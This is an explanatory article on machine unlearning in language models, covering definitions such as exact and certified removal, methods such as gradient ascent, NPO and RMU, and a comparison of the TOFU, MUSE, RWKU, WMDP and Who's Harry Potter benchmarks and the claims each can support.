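# Unlearning benchmarks for language models: which tests support which claims

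## What does it mean to say that a language model has unlearned something?

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove something from a trained model. Originally, the goal was to remove data, so that a model trained on a person's records would end up as if it had been trained without them. Researchers working on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also use the term for stopping a model from quoting a novel, changing what it answers about a person, or making it worse at questions about dangerous viruses. These are different goals, and a test of one may provide no evidence about the others.

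### A request to delete one person's data

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data. This is easy in a customer database, where someone can delete the person's row.

The same request can go differently with a language model. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, by the privacy organisation noyb, describes a 2024 complaint from a man whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, arguing that it had no way to correct it. The company could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that would block all information about him.

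The reason lies in how training works. A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start at random values. The training program takes a small batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats this with the next batch. It never writes a fact such as a birthday to an address where someone could later look it up.

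Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, gave four reasons why nobody can simply reverse the effect of one record. There was no workable measure of how a single record changes the weights of a complex model. Batches arrive in random order, so a second run on the same data produces different weights. Each update depends on all the updates before it. And many different sets of weights fit the same data about equally well. The dependence on earlier updates is probably the hardest to get around, because even a developer who had logged the exact update that a record caused, and subtracted it, would leave in place every later update, all of which started from weights that the record had already changed.

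Regulators describe the problem in similar terms. An expert report from the EDPB (2025), the board of the EU's data protection authorities, compares models to lossy compressors of their training data. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), the French authority, CNIL, calls the contribution of each piece of data to a model "diffuse" and treats methods of tracing it as unfinished research. CNIL holds that GDPR rights apply to a model from which people can extract personal data, though lawyers still dispute how far Article 17 applies to models.

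### The retrained reference

The training set stores examples as separate records that developers can delete, but the model's weights do not. Removing the unwanted examples and training a new model on the rest is therefore a remedy that certainly works.

The forget set $F$ contains the examples from the full training set $D$ that the model should unlearn, or questions that represent them. The retain set $R = D \setminus F$ contains the data or questions on which the model should not change. The standard of comparison is the retrained reference, a model trained in the same way on $R$ alone.

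Since training involves chance, $R$ leads not to one model but to a spread of possible models, some more probable than others. The definition of exact unlearning takes account of that. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R),$$

where $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning, $\Theta_R$ is a model trained on $R$, and $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the probability distribution over models. Training on everything and then unlearning $F$ must produce the same distribution as never training on $F$ at all. This is much more than giving the same answers to some list of prompts.

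Approximate unlearning relaxes the equality, requiring only that the distance between the two distributions be at most a tolerance $\tau$. The researcher chooses $\tau$ and how to measure the distance. Yoon and colleagues leave the choice of measure open, so it may compare the models' weights or their behaviour, meaning what they output on a stated collection of prompts. The retrained reference is the same for every choice.

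The best-known version uses two small numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, introduced it under the name certified removal and took its form from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much any one record can affect a result. For every set $S$ of possible models, it requires

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta,$$

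and the same with $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_R$ exchanged. In words: pick any property a model might have, say, that it completes a certain sentence with a certain phone number. The property must be about as probable after unlearning as after retraining. The number $\varepsilon$ caps the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ allows a small chance that the cap fails. Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, and that 2% of retrained models would have the property. Then between about 1.7% and 2.3% of unlearned models may have it. Someone who examines the finished model can therefore learn very little about whether the phone number was ever in the data. With both numbers at zero the condition becomes exact unlearning, as *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes.

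Requiring an unlearned model's weights to be close to those of a retrained model is not enough, because the weights can still reveal that an example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear model in which each training example has its own input coordinate, so the weight on that coordinate is zero unless the example was in the data. An unlearning method that shrinks the weight to a tiny nonzero number comes very close to the retrained model, but the nonzero weight still reveals that the example was used. Guo and colleagues' own method adds random noise during training to hide such traces.

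A model trained with differential privacy meets the approximate definition before any unlearning, since no single record affected it much. Bourtoule and colleagues do not count this as forgetting, because their definition requires that a forgotten record contribute nothing to the model, not just very little.

Guarantees of this kind exist, but mostly for small models or for models whose developers planned for deletion before training. Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into shards, trained a separate model on each, saving checkpoints, and combined the models' predictions by vote. They could then delete a record by retraining only its shard's model from the last checkpoint before that record was used. On a simple task with purchase records, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. On the image collection ImageNet, it was only 1.36 times as fast and lowered accuracy by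 19.45 percentage points, though starting from a pretrained model reduced that loss to about 2 points. For large language models, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls sharding and checkpointing impractical once training is over, and says even partial retraining takes too much computation at billions of parameters. The certified method of Guo and colleagues covers linear models and needs second derivatives that are impractical to compute at this scale. Unlearning methods for language models therefore usually aim to match the retrained reference without proof that they do.

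The target may also not always be well defined. Developers train language models in stages, and in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) applied the same unlearning procedure, which uses only the forget set, to two models that had gone through the same stages in different orders. They proved that for linear regression, the gap between the two models' predictions grows exponentially with the number of unlearning steps, so at most one of the models can stay near a single retrained reference. They also fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets, placing the forget set at a different position each time. After identical unlearning, the loss of accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 20% between orders.

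Giving each training order its own reference helps only partly. In the linear case, the two references would stay a fixed distance apart while the two unlearned models kept drifting away from each other, so after a long enough run at least one model would still fail to match its reference. Using the right reference also requires knowing the training history, which outsiders rarely know. The result does not extend to methods that also use retained data.

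### From removing data to suppressing outputs

A classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has the same two possible outputs before and after unlearning, whereas a generative model can output almost anything. People who object to a generative model usually object to something it produced. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) attributes the widening of the field to this difference. It distinguishes targeted removal, which takes away the effect of training data on the model, from targeted suppression, which keeps certain content out of the outputs. Achieving one of these goals does not achieve the other.

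Removing examples from the training data and retraining does not guarantee that a model can't work out the same information from other examples. If a developer deletes every document containing a particular phone number and retrains, the new model may still produce it, having seen many other phone numbers. Bogen and colleagues give a real case from image generation. The training data of a model called CommonCanvas contained Mickey Mouse only in people's personal photographs, yet the model can draw him on request. In their more worrying example, a model retrained without one person's health records, but with those of many similar people, might infer that person's condition from a few public facts in the prompt. Because of such cases, they put "gold standard", the usual name for retraining from scratch, in quotation marks.

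Suppression has the opposite problem. An output filter can block pictures of Spiderman while leaving the model unchanged. The filter probably needs training on pictures of Spiderman to detect him, so the system as a whole may contain as much information about Spiderman as before.

Companies and regulators already work with both goals. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* notes that people sometimes call their request an "erasure", but the company offers to stop the information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. CNIL distinguishes the two goals. It ranks retraining as the most effective response to an erasure request because retraining erases the data inside the model. Where retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL recommends filters, but states that they leave the data in the model. If a public figure asked for erasure from a large language model,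 the cost of retraining would in principle justify a refusal.

### Five goals under one name

Removal and suppression are the main division. Within it, researchers pursue at least five goals under the name of unlearning.

Data deletion, the classical goal of unlearning, means making the model exactly or approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted data. Some authors use the term more narrowly. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), it means removing a record from the stored data, which by itself doesn't change a model that has already been trained.

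Output suppression aims to stop a model or system from producing certain content, whether or not its weights still encode it. Trained refusal is a special case in which training also sets the reply that users get instead, a polite "I don't know" or "I can't help with that".

Capability reduction aims to make a model worse at a class of tasks. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, want models without the knowledge that would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They contrast this with refusal training, which attackers can get around. A model that lacks the knowledge can't provide it even when an attack succeeds. Their goal also differs from that of older work on erasing particular samples, because it hardly matters to them which documents the knowledge came from.

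Knowledge editing replaces one answer with another, and the difficulty is deciding which related answers should also change. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must no longer state that Paris is the capital of France may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

Data deletion is the only goal for which the training data determines what counts as success. For the other four, someone has to write a policy, and two sensible people may write different ones. Some requests can't be treated as data deletion. As Xu and colleagues observe, a fact or a skill may come from records that nobody can identify, and then there is no forget set to leave out of training. People disagree about whether the other four goals should be called "unlearning".

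### The main families of methods

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the model's error on the forget set. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, used it to make models forget chosen pieces of text and saw little damage to the larger models. But Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that performance can collapse within a short run, after which the model produces gibberish. This can happen because error has no upper limit, and the updates to the weights stay large even after the model gives the unwanted text a probability near zero.

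Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), pushes in the same direction but eases off. Let $r$ be the probability the model now gives to a forget example, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. The NPO loss for that example is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive setting. Differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent update times $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. This factor is 1 at the start. With $\beta = 1$, it has dropped to about 0.18 by the time the probability has fallen to a tenth, and it goes on shrinking towards zero.

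Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), an early form of which they called CUT. RMU fine-tunes the model so that its internal activations on forget-set text move towards a fixed random vector, while those on other text stay near their original values. Refusal training fine-tunes the model to answer forget-set questions with a stock phrase such as "I don't know". Inference-time filters leave the weights alone and check or change the prompt, the output or both.

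Researchers do not agree on which of these methods remove anything. The survey *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by what their designers intend. Removal-intended methods are meant to eliminate the model's internal knowledge or the trace of training on the forget set. Suppression-intended methods are meant to restrict the model's output, even though it may still encode the material. The survey counts gradient ascent and NPO as removal and RMU as suppression, although Li and colleagues present RMU as removing hazardous knowledge. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, because the only direct effect of either method is to lower the probability of selected text.

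The evidence so far favours the second view of gradient ascent. Ren and colleagues themselves report that there is no theoretical guarantee, and no direct experimental evidence, that it achieves removal. Altered prompts can bring back answers that seemed gone, and so can further training, even on other material.

### One request, five kinds of success

Suppose a novelist asks a developer to make its model forget her. Yoon and colleagues discuss the same request for Stephen King and note that it could cover facts about his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of adaptations. Suppose also that, after the developer has acted on the novelist's request, a user asks the model for the title of her most famous book and it answers correctly.

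| Goal | What success would be | The correct title |
|---|---|---|
| Data deletion | The model behaves like one trained without the chosen documents | No failure, if the retrained reference gives it too |
| Output suppression | No passage or fact on an agreed list reaches a user | A failure, if the title is on the list |
| Capability reduction | The model does badly on questions about her work in general, including ones nobody wrote in advance | One wrong sign among many questions |
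| Knowledge editing | The model gives a chosen replacement answer, and keeps to it when the wording changes | A failure, if the edit covered the title |
| Trained refusal | The model declines questions about her and still answers questions about other writers | A failure |

The first row depends heavily on which documents the developer put in the forget set. If that set holds only the text of her novels, then newspapers, library catalogues and fan pages remain in the retain set, and the retrained reference will almost certainly give the correct title. A model that failed to answer would then be further from the reference than one that answered correctly. If the forget set includes every page that mentions her, the reference might confidently give a wrong title, and a faithfully unlearned model should behave similarly.

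Suppose a model answers "I don't know" to every question about a person it was meant to forget. It has done what trained refusal requires, and it will pass most tests of output suppression. It fails as data deletion, because a model retrained without her data would have answered, rightly or wrongly. But it gets a perfect score on a benchmark that counts any missing answer as forgetting. To judge a report that a model has unlearned something, readers need to know which of these claims the report makes and which test would support it.

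## What was each of the main benchmarks built to measure?

Researchers usually back a claim of unlearning with a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of data, questions and scoring rules for comparing methods. Five widely used benchmarks appeared between October 2023 and July 2024. They differ in their goals and, above all, in what they compare the unlearned model with. TOFU and MUSE provide a reference model retrained without the data to be forgotten, while Who's Harry Potter, RWKU and WMDP lack one for different reasons.

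### Who's Harry Potter: a method with a test attached

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make a chat version of Meta's Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books. Copyright was one of their main concerns, as AI companies were already facing lawsuits over training data. Their stated aim was to approximate data deletion by making the model behave like one retrained without the books, without actually retraining it. Their method took about one GPU-hour, compared with the more than 184,000 Meta had spent training the original model.

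Eldan and Russinovich's method estimates, for every token in the Harry Potter books, what a model that had never seen them would predict next. They trained a copy of the model further on the books and noted which words became more probable, since those words probably depend on the books. They also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and phrases peculiar to the series, each with a generic substitute ("Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts), and recorded what the original model predicted after the substitution. They then fine-tuned the model to make these generic predictions on the real text. Their forget set held 2.1 million tokens from the books and another million from synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them.

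The two researchers wrote two familiarity scores to check the result. For the first, the model completed 300 prompts based on passages from the books, and GPT-4 sorted the completions into four classes. A completion with names or details unique to the books counted five times as much as one that only mentioned wizardry in general, and lucky guesses scored zero. GPT-4 did this inaccurately, so the researchers also inspected the final model's completions by hand. The second score used 30 prompts such as "Harry Potter studies" and added up the probability of every next word that only a reader of the books would expect. For that prompt, the original model gave "magic" a probability of 0.22. After 120 steps of unlearning, the probability was zero to four decimal places, and the most probable next word was "the".

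Over those 120 steps, the completion score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 and the probability score from 0.244 to 0.006. Accuracy on each of seven common benchmarks fell by less than 0.03. These 2023 results come from one small model.

Lower familiarity is better on both scores, and neither has a target value based on how a model trained without the books would score. Eldan and Russinovich never trained such a model, and they did not have Llama's training data. As a result, their test does not fully match their objective. A model retrained without the novels would probably still know the title of the novelist's most famous book and the names of Harry's best friends, so a familiarity score near zero may be further from that model's score than a moderate one. Eldan and Russinovich knew that their method might also remove knowledge from other sources, such as the Wikipedia article on the books, and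 assumed that some further fine-tuning could restore it.

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks, such as Hogwarts appearing in a list of fictional schools, but none that required having read the books. They warned that testing with prompts could miss knowledge that a more determined attacker would find. They also noted that the series' unusual names may have made unlearning easier, and that GPT-4 already had knowledge of the books when it listed those names. They did not know whether the method would work on non-fiction, where the material to forget may be an idea rather than a name. They released the model and invited others to challenge it. One reply, *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), states in its subtitle that removing Harry Potter is "harder than reported".

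Later researchers adopted the prompts as a benchmark. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) reused 250 of them and added ICLM-7B, a model whose pretraining data did not include the series, as a proxy reference.

### TOFU: authors who never existed

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses invented facts to make it easier to train a reference model that never saw the facts to be forgotten. Because the invented facts appear nowhere else, a model can learn them only from the short fine-tuning in which the researchers teach them. The researchers can therefore produce the reference model by repeating that fine-tuning without those facts, which takes little compute.

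TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) simulates the case of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and exercises the right to be forgotten. Maini and colleagues doubted that it makes sense for a model to forget a former president or a pop star, and thought removing public figures was much less urgent.

GPT-4 wrote the data, which consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictitious authors. In a trial run with a simple prompt, most of the authors it produced were born in the 1970s, and their book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". A model that had learned such patterns in pretraining could guess answers. For the final version, the researchers therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre, parents' occupations and other attributes in advance, and took words for the book titles from a list of real books.

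TOFU fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 of its question-answer pairs. It measured learning with ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that also appear, in the same order, in the model's answer. Llama's score rose from 0.36 to 0.98. It probably scored 0.36 before fine-tuning because its answers repeated much of the question's wording, so a low ROUGE score doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows anything.

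TOFU has three forget sets, with 1, 5 and 10 percent of the authors. They contain 2, 10 and 20 authors, with 40, 200 and 400 questions respectively. The remaining authors form the retain set. Each split has a retrained reference, which Maini and colleagues call the retain model. It is the same pretrained model, fine-tuned only on the retain set.

**The truth ratio.** Fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact sentence in the training data, and unlearning may lower the probability of that sentence while the model still prefers the true answer in other words. The truth ratio is meant to catch this. For a question $q$, GPT-4 supplies a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the right answer and five wrong answers $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_5$ that keep its general form. Then

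$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where $P(a \mid q)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $a$, and $|a|$ is the answer's length in tokens. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so that long answers do not lose merely because they are long.

Suppose the question is which genre an invented author writes in. The paraphrased right answer has ten tokens, and the model gives it a probability of 0.006. Adjusted for length by taking the tenth root, this is about 0.60. If the five wrong answers, adjusted in the same way, average 0.30, the truth ratio is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, so the model favors the right answer. After some unlearning, the right answer might be at 0.40 and the wrong ones at 0.38 on average, for a ratio of 0.95 and almost no preference. After too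 much, the right answer might be at 0.10 and the wrong ones at 0.30, for a ratio of 3. The model then favors the wrong answers, which would not be expected if it had simply never been trained on information about the author.

**Forget quality.** The standard for the truth ratio is therefore not some fixed number but whatever the retrained reference gives. Maini and colleagues compute the ratio for every forget question, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference, and compare the two collections with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any value $x$, one can count the share of questions whose ratio is at most $x$ under each model. The test statistic $D$ is the largest gap between the two shares at any $x$. With $n$ questions, the formula in their appendix reduces to

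$$p = 2e^{-nD^2},$$

capped at 1. Forget quality is this p-value. On the 5 percent forget set, with its 200 questions, a largest gap of 0.1 gives a forget quality of about 0.27, and a gap of 0.2 gives about 0.0007. Below 0.05, the usual threshold, the test has detected that the unlearned model differs from the reference. A high value means only that the test found no difference, which is easier to achieve when there are few questions.

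A second score, model utility, measures how well the model keeps what it should retain. It combines answer probability, ROUGE and a rescaled truth ratio on each of three sets of questions: the retained fictitious authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. Maini and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, so a single value near zero pulls the score down sharply.

The TOFU paper warns against reading forget quality alone. A broken model that writes gibberish may give very low probabilities to right and wrong answers alike. Its truth ratios can then resemble those of the retrained reference model, even though its weights are very different. Model utility is meant to expose such cases.

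Maini and colleagues' sanity checks mostly support the metric. Two references trained on 90 and 99 percent of the authors had a p-value of 0.77 when compared on forget questions, as expected, and a model with random weights failed clearly. But the plain pretrained Llama, which was not trained on any of the authors, got only 0.0031 against the 90 percent reference and 0.03 against the 95 percent one. The paper counts these as passes, though both are below 0.05. The scores are probably low because the 90 percent reference learned the style of TOFU biographies from its 180 authors, so a model can't match it just by lacking knowledge of the other 20.

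The benchmark's scope is limited by design. It covers only forgetting what a model learned in fine-tuning, not in pretraining, and the target is everything about a person rather than one fact or one kind of behaviour. It provides the forget and retain sets, which someone would have to find in practice. It also compares one unlearned model with one reference model, whereas a real test of the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition would need many of each.

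In January 2024, none of the four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried on TOFU did well. On the 1 percent forget set, forget quality for Llama never rose above 0.01. On larger sets, some runs scored high, but the models had become useless. By June 2024, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1 percent set. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models.

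### MUSE: real texts and six criteria

TOFU consists of short questions and answers about fictional people. Like TOFU, *MUSE* (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation; Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a reference model that takes little compute to retrain, but it applies the idea to long real texts. It was built to cover what both the data owner who asks for removal and the company that runs the model might want.

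There are two collections, News and Books. News consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, divided at random into a forget set of 0.8 million tokens, a retain set and a holdout set. Books has the Harry Potter series as its forget set and pages from a fan encyclopedia as its retain set, because a model that has unlearned the novels should still know what fans have written about them.

The starting models must not have been trained on the material. Lee and colleagues used Llama-2-7B for News, which Meta released before the articles appeared, and ICLM-7B for Books. They fine-tuned each starting model on the forget and retain sets together to get the model that needs unlearning, and on the retain set alone to get the retrained reference.

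Three of the six criteria cover what the data owner wants. The first is that the model should not reproduce the text. Lee and colleagues give the model the opening of a passage from the forget set and use ROUGE to measure how closely its continuation matches the real one. VerbMem is the average of these scores. The second is that the model should not be able to answer questions about the content. GPT-4 wrote questions that only someone who had seen a given excerpt could answer, with each answer copied word for word from the excerpt. KnowMem is the average ROUGE score of the model's answers.

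The third criterion is that nobody should be able to tell that the text was ever in the training data. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model for diagnosing a disease, where the mere fact that it trained on a patient's record would connect the patient with the disease. Their measure uses membership inference. A model usually finds text from its training data less surprising than similar new text, so a test called Min-K% Prob scores each passage by how improbable the model finds its least expected tokens. The AUC, a number from 0 to 1, then summarises how well these scores separate the forget set from the holdout set, which the model never saw. In MUSE, an AUC of 0.5 means no separation. Near 0, the forget set is plainly familiar. Near 1, the model finds it stranger than text it has never seen, which also gives it away. The privacy leakage score compares this with the retrained reference:

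$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}(f_{\text{unlearn}}) - \text{AUC}(f_{\text{retrain}})}{\text{AUC}(f_{\text{retrain}})}.$$

On News, the retrained reference had an AUC of 0.47. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.10 would score (0.10 − 0.47) / 0.47, or about −79%, which Lee and colleagues call under-unlearning. A model with an AUC of 0.70 would score about +49%, which they call over-unlearning. They accept scores between −5% and +5%. Dividing by the reference's AUC instead of 0.5 allows for any slight difference there may already be between the forget and holdout texts.

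The other three criteria reflect the company's needs. The model should stay useful after unlearning, even when the forget set is large and when unlearning requests arrive one after another.

| Criterion | Measure | What counts as good |
|---|---|---|
| No verbatim memorization | VerbMem on the forget set | Lower is better; the reference's score is given alongside |
| No knowledge memorization | KnowMem on the forget set | Lower is better; the reference's score is given alongside |
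| No privacy leakage | PrivLeak | As close to the retrained reference as possible, in both directions |
| Utility preservation | KnowMem on the retain set | Higher is better; the reference's score is given alongside |
| Scalability | Change in utility as the forget set grows | As little loss as possible |
| Sustainability | Change in utility over successive requests | As little loss as possible |

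Lee and colleagues start from the ideal that an unlearned model should score about the same on any metric as a model retrained without the forget set, but PrivLeak is their only metric that compares the two. On News, the retrained model scored 20.8 out of 100 on VerbMem and 33.1 on KnowMem, even though it had never seen the forget set, because sensible guesses share words with the correct text. Plain gradient ascent scored 0 on both. Lee and colleagues count that as success, though it would be a large error if the metrics measured distance from the retrained model.

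PrivLeak isn't enough on its own either, because a model can do better on this privacy test by losing the ability to answer anything. On News, the same gradient ascent model had a PrivLeak of 5.2%, closer to the ideal of zero than any of the other seven methods, but its utility was 0.

MUSE's baseline results from July 2024 were poor overall. Most methods reduced memorization, but nearly all leaked whether a text had been in the training data, and utility dropped further as forget sets grew and unlearning requests accumulated. MUSE does not test whether someone could recover the text from the model's internal activations, or whether the model can still be fine-tuned or learn from examples in a prompt. It also gives no formal guarantee. Lee and colleagues tested only books and news, on models of a single size.

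### RWKU: famous people and no training data

In TOFU and MUSE, researchers first train a model on the material and then try to remove it. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, objected that real unlearning requests concern knowledge from pretraining, which may come from many passages that nobody can find. They also worried that giving a developer the private text again for unlearning could leak it. Their benchmark, Real-World Knowledge Unlearning, therefore supplies neither a forget corpus nor a retain corpus. A method gets the original model and a person's name, usually with a short description to avoid confusion.

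Jin and colleagues chose 200 famous people as the unlearning targets for RWKU. They started from a public ranking of fame and kept the people with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages. They used famous people, rather than invented ones as TOFU does, because the same benchmark works on many models only if all of them already know the people. To check that they do, Jin and colleagues compared how well several models could complete text from those Wikipedia pages and from obscure or very recent ones.

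RWKU has no forget corpus, so its 13,131 probes define what the model should forget. Of these, 3,268 are Wikipedia sentences with a blank to fill in, 2,879 are ordinary questions, and 6,984 are adversarial probes of nine kinds, including multiple-choice questions, questions in other languages and questions whose answer is the target person's name. GPT-4 drafted the probes, and Jin and colleagues kept those that LLaMA3 8B could answer. The score is ROUGE-L recall, and lower is better.

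A further 11,379 probes test neighbouring knowledge. If the target is Stephen King, the model should no longer be able to say who wrote *The Shining* but should still be able to say who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Standard benchmarks also measure general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall and fluency.

RWKU has no retrained model to compare against, because nobody can find all the training passages that would have to be left out. Its forget score therefore counts any failure to give the expected answer as forgetting.

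A low RWKU score is not enough to show that knowledge has been removed from the model. One baseline, in-context unlearning, leaves the weights unchanged and instructs the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person. On LLaMA3, it had the lowest overall forget score of all the methods. It cut the score on ordinary questions about the person from 76.4 to 1.9, and the score on neighbouring knowledge from 90.7 to 55.7. It had much less effect on the smaller Phi-3 model, apparently because Phi-3 follows instructions less well.

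The different kinds of probe catch some shallow forgetting. Fine-tuning LLaMA3 to reply "I do not know the answer" reduced its score on ordinary questions to 13.4, but its score on filling in blanks fell only from 85.9 to 72.7.

Jin and colleagues also include membership inference, but they have no reference to compare against, so their score means something different from MUSE's. They expect a well-unlearned model to assign much lower probability to text about the target than to unrelated text, and a higher score on text about the target is always better. One version of gradient ascent raised that score from an average of 227 to 1,641. In MUSE, such an extreme result would probably count as over-unlearning and a leak.

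Jin and colleagues want future versions to cover events and concepts as well as people, use stronger attacks, and include metrics that balance forgetting against damage to neighbouring knowledge. They used LLaMA3 to filter the probes, so other models know less of the material before any unlearning. Phi-3, for example, scored only 47.4 on the ordinary questions.

### WMDP: questions that stand in for dangerous ones

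The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) targets a range of abilities rather than a person, as RWKU does. Li and colleagues built WMDP to measure how much hazardous knowledge models have and to compare methods of reducing it. Developers had kept most of their own tests of this kind private, which made it hard for outsiders to work on the problem.

WMDP has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000. They first described how an attacker might use a language model, stage by stage, and then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

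The name includes the word "proxy" because the questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, lies close to it or forms one component of it. Publishing dangerous questions and answers would help attackers, so Li and colleagues also removed anything that experts flagged as sensitive. They hoped that a model which lost this surrounding knowledge would lose the dangerous knowledge too, and they had some evidence for this. Two models had similar accuracy on the public biosecurity questions and on 122 others withheld as too sensitive to publish, both before and after unlearning.

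The multiple-choice format also makes the benchmark a less direct measure of whether a model could help an attacker. Scoring is automatic because the model's answer is whichever of A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability, and guessing scores 25% on average. Li and colleagues conclude that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but that one with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

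No subset of the training data corresponds to all the knowledge WMDP tests, because the goal is to reduce that knowledge whichever documents it came from. Li and colleagues want methods that generalise from limited samples to a whole field, so unlearning methods are not supposed to train on the WMDP questions. They train on the biology papers from which Li and colleagues drew questions, and on GitHub material about the cybersecurity topics. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), like other later work, calls these collections the forget set, but they are samples of a subject and not a record of what any model trained on. Without a defined subset $F$ of the training data $D$, no reference model can be retrained on $D \setminus F$ for WMDP.

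An unlearning method succeeds if the model then has low accuracy on WMDP but keeps steady scores on two general tests, MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across many subjects) and MT-Bench (which rates conversation). In the first results, from 2024, CUT, the early form of RMU, reduced the accuracy of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions. Zephyr's MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

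Li and colleagues pointed out that this average hid sharp drops in accuracy on the two MMLU subjects closest to the target, virology and computer security. The method had therefore also removed introductory knowledge that students and defenders need. To check whether the unlearned models kept knowledge that their answers did not reveal, they trained simple classifiers to read the right option from the models' internal activations. These classifiers did only slightly better than chance. But CUT did not stop people from teaching the knowledge back to a model whose weights they could download. Li and colleagues offered the chemistry questions only for measurement, because they were not sure that unlearning chemistry knowledge would be worth the damage to the model's general abilities.

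### The five benchmarks compared

| Benchmark | Goal its authors stated | How the target is specified | Reference | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter | Approximate data deletion, with copyright as a main motive | The text of the books, plus synthetic text about them | None | Two familiarity scores; lower is better |
| TOFU | Data deletion for a little-known person | All questions about 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | Retrained, for the fine-tuning stage | Forget quality, a p-value against the reference, read together with model utility |
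| MUSE | Data deletion that satisfies both data owners and companies | News articles, or the Harry Potter books | Retrained, for the fine-tuning stage | Six criteria; only privacy leakage rewards closeness to the reference |
| RWKU | Removal of knowledge about a real person | A famous person's name | None | ROUGE-L recall on the probes; lower is better |
| WMDP | Capability reduction | Fields of hazardous knowledge, with sample documents | None | Multiple-choice accuracy; lower is better, with 25% as chance |

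## How do benchmarks come to be used for other goals?

Each of the five benchmarks has a stated goal, but anyone can download one and use it for a different purpose. Researchers can use TOFU's questions to score a deletion method, a trained refusal, or a filter that only looks for names, but the score may not support their claim. Psychologists have long faced the same problem, because they test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

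### Validity depends on the claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the concept of construct validity to language models, and defines it as how far a benchmark score counts as evidence for a claim about the thing the benchmark's makers want to measure. The paper splits a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is reasoning in several steps, the task is to solve school word problems, and the metric is the share of exactly right answers. Even if all three are sound, a claim that somebody bases on the result can still be wrong.

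A benchmark's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. Suppose an unlearned model gets 26% on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. This is strong evidence that the model does badly on such four-option questions. It is weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because other ways of asking may still elicit it. It is no evidence that the model resembles one retrained without certain biology papers. The retrained model might score 50% because it learned much of the same material from textbooks, in which case the unlearned model's 26% would be evidence that the two models differ.

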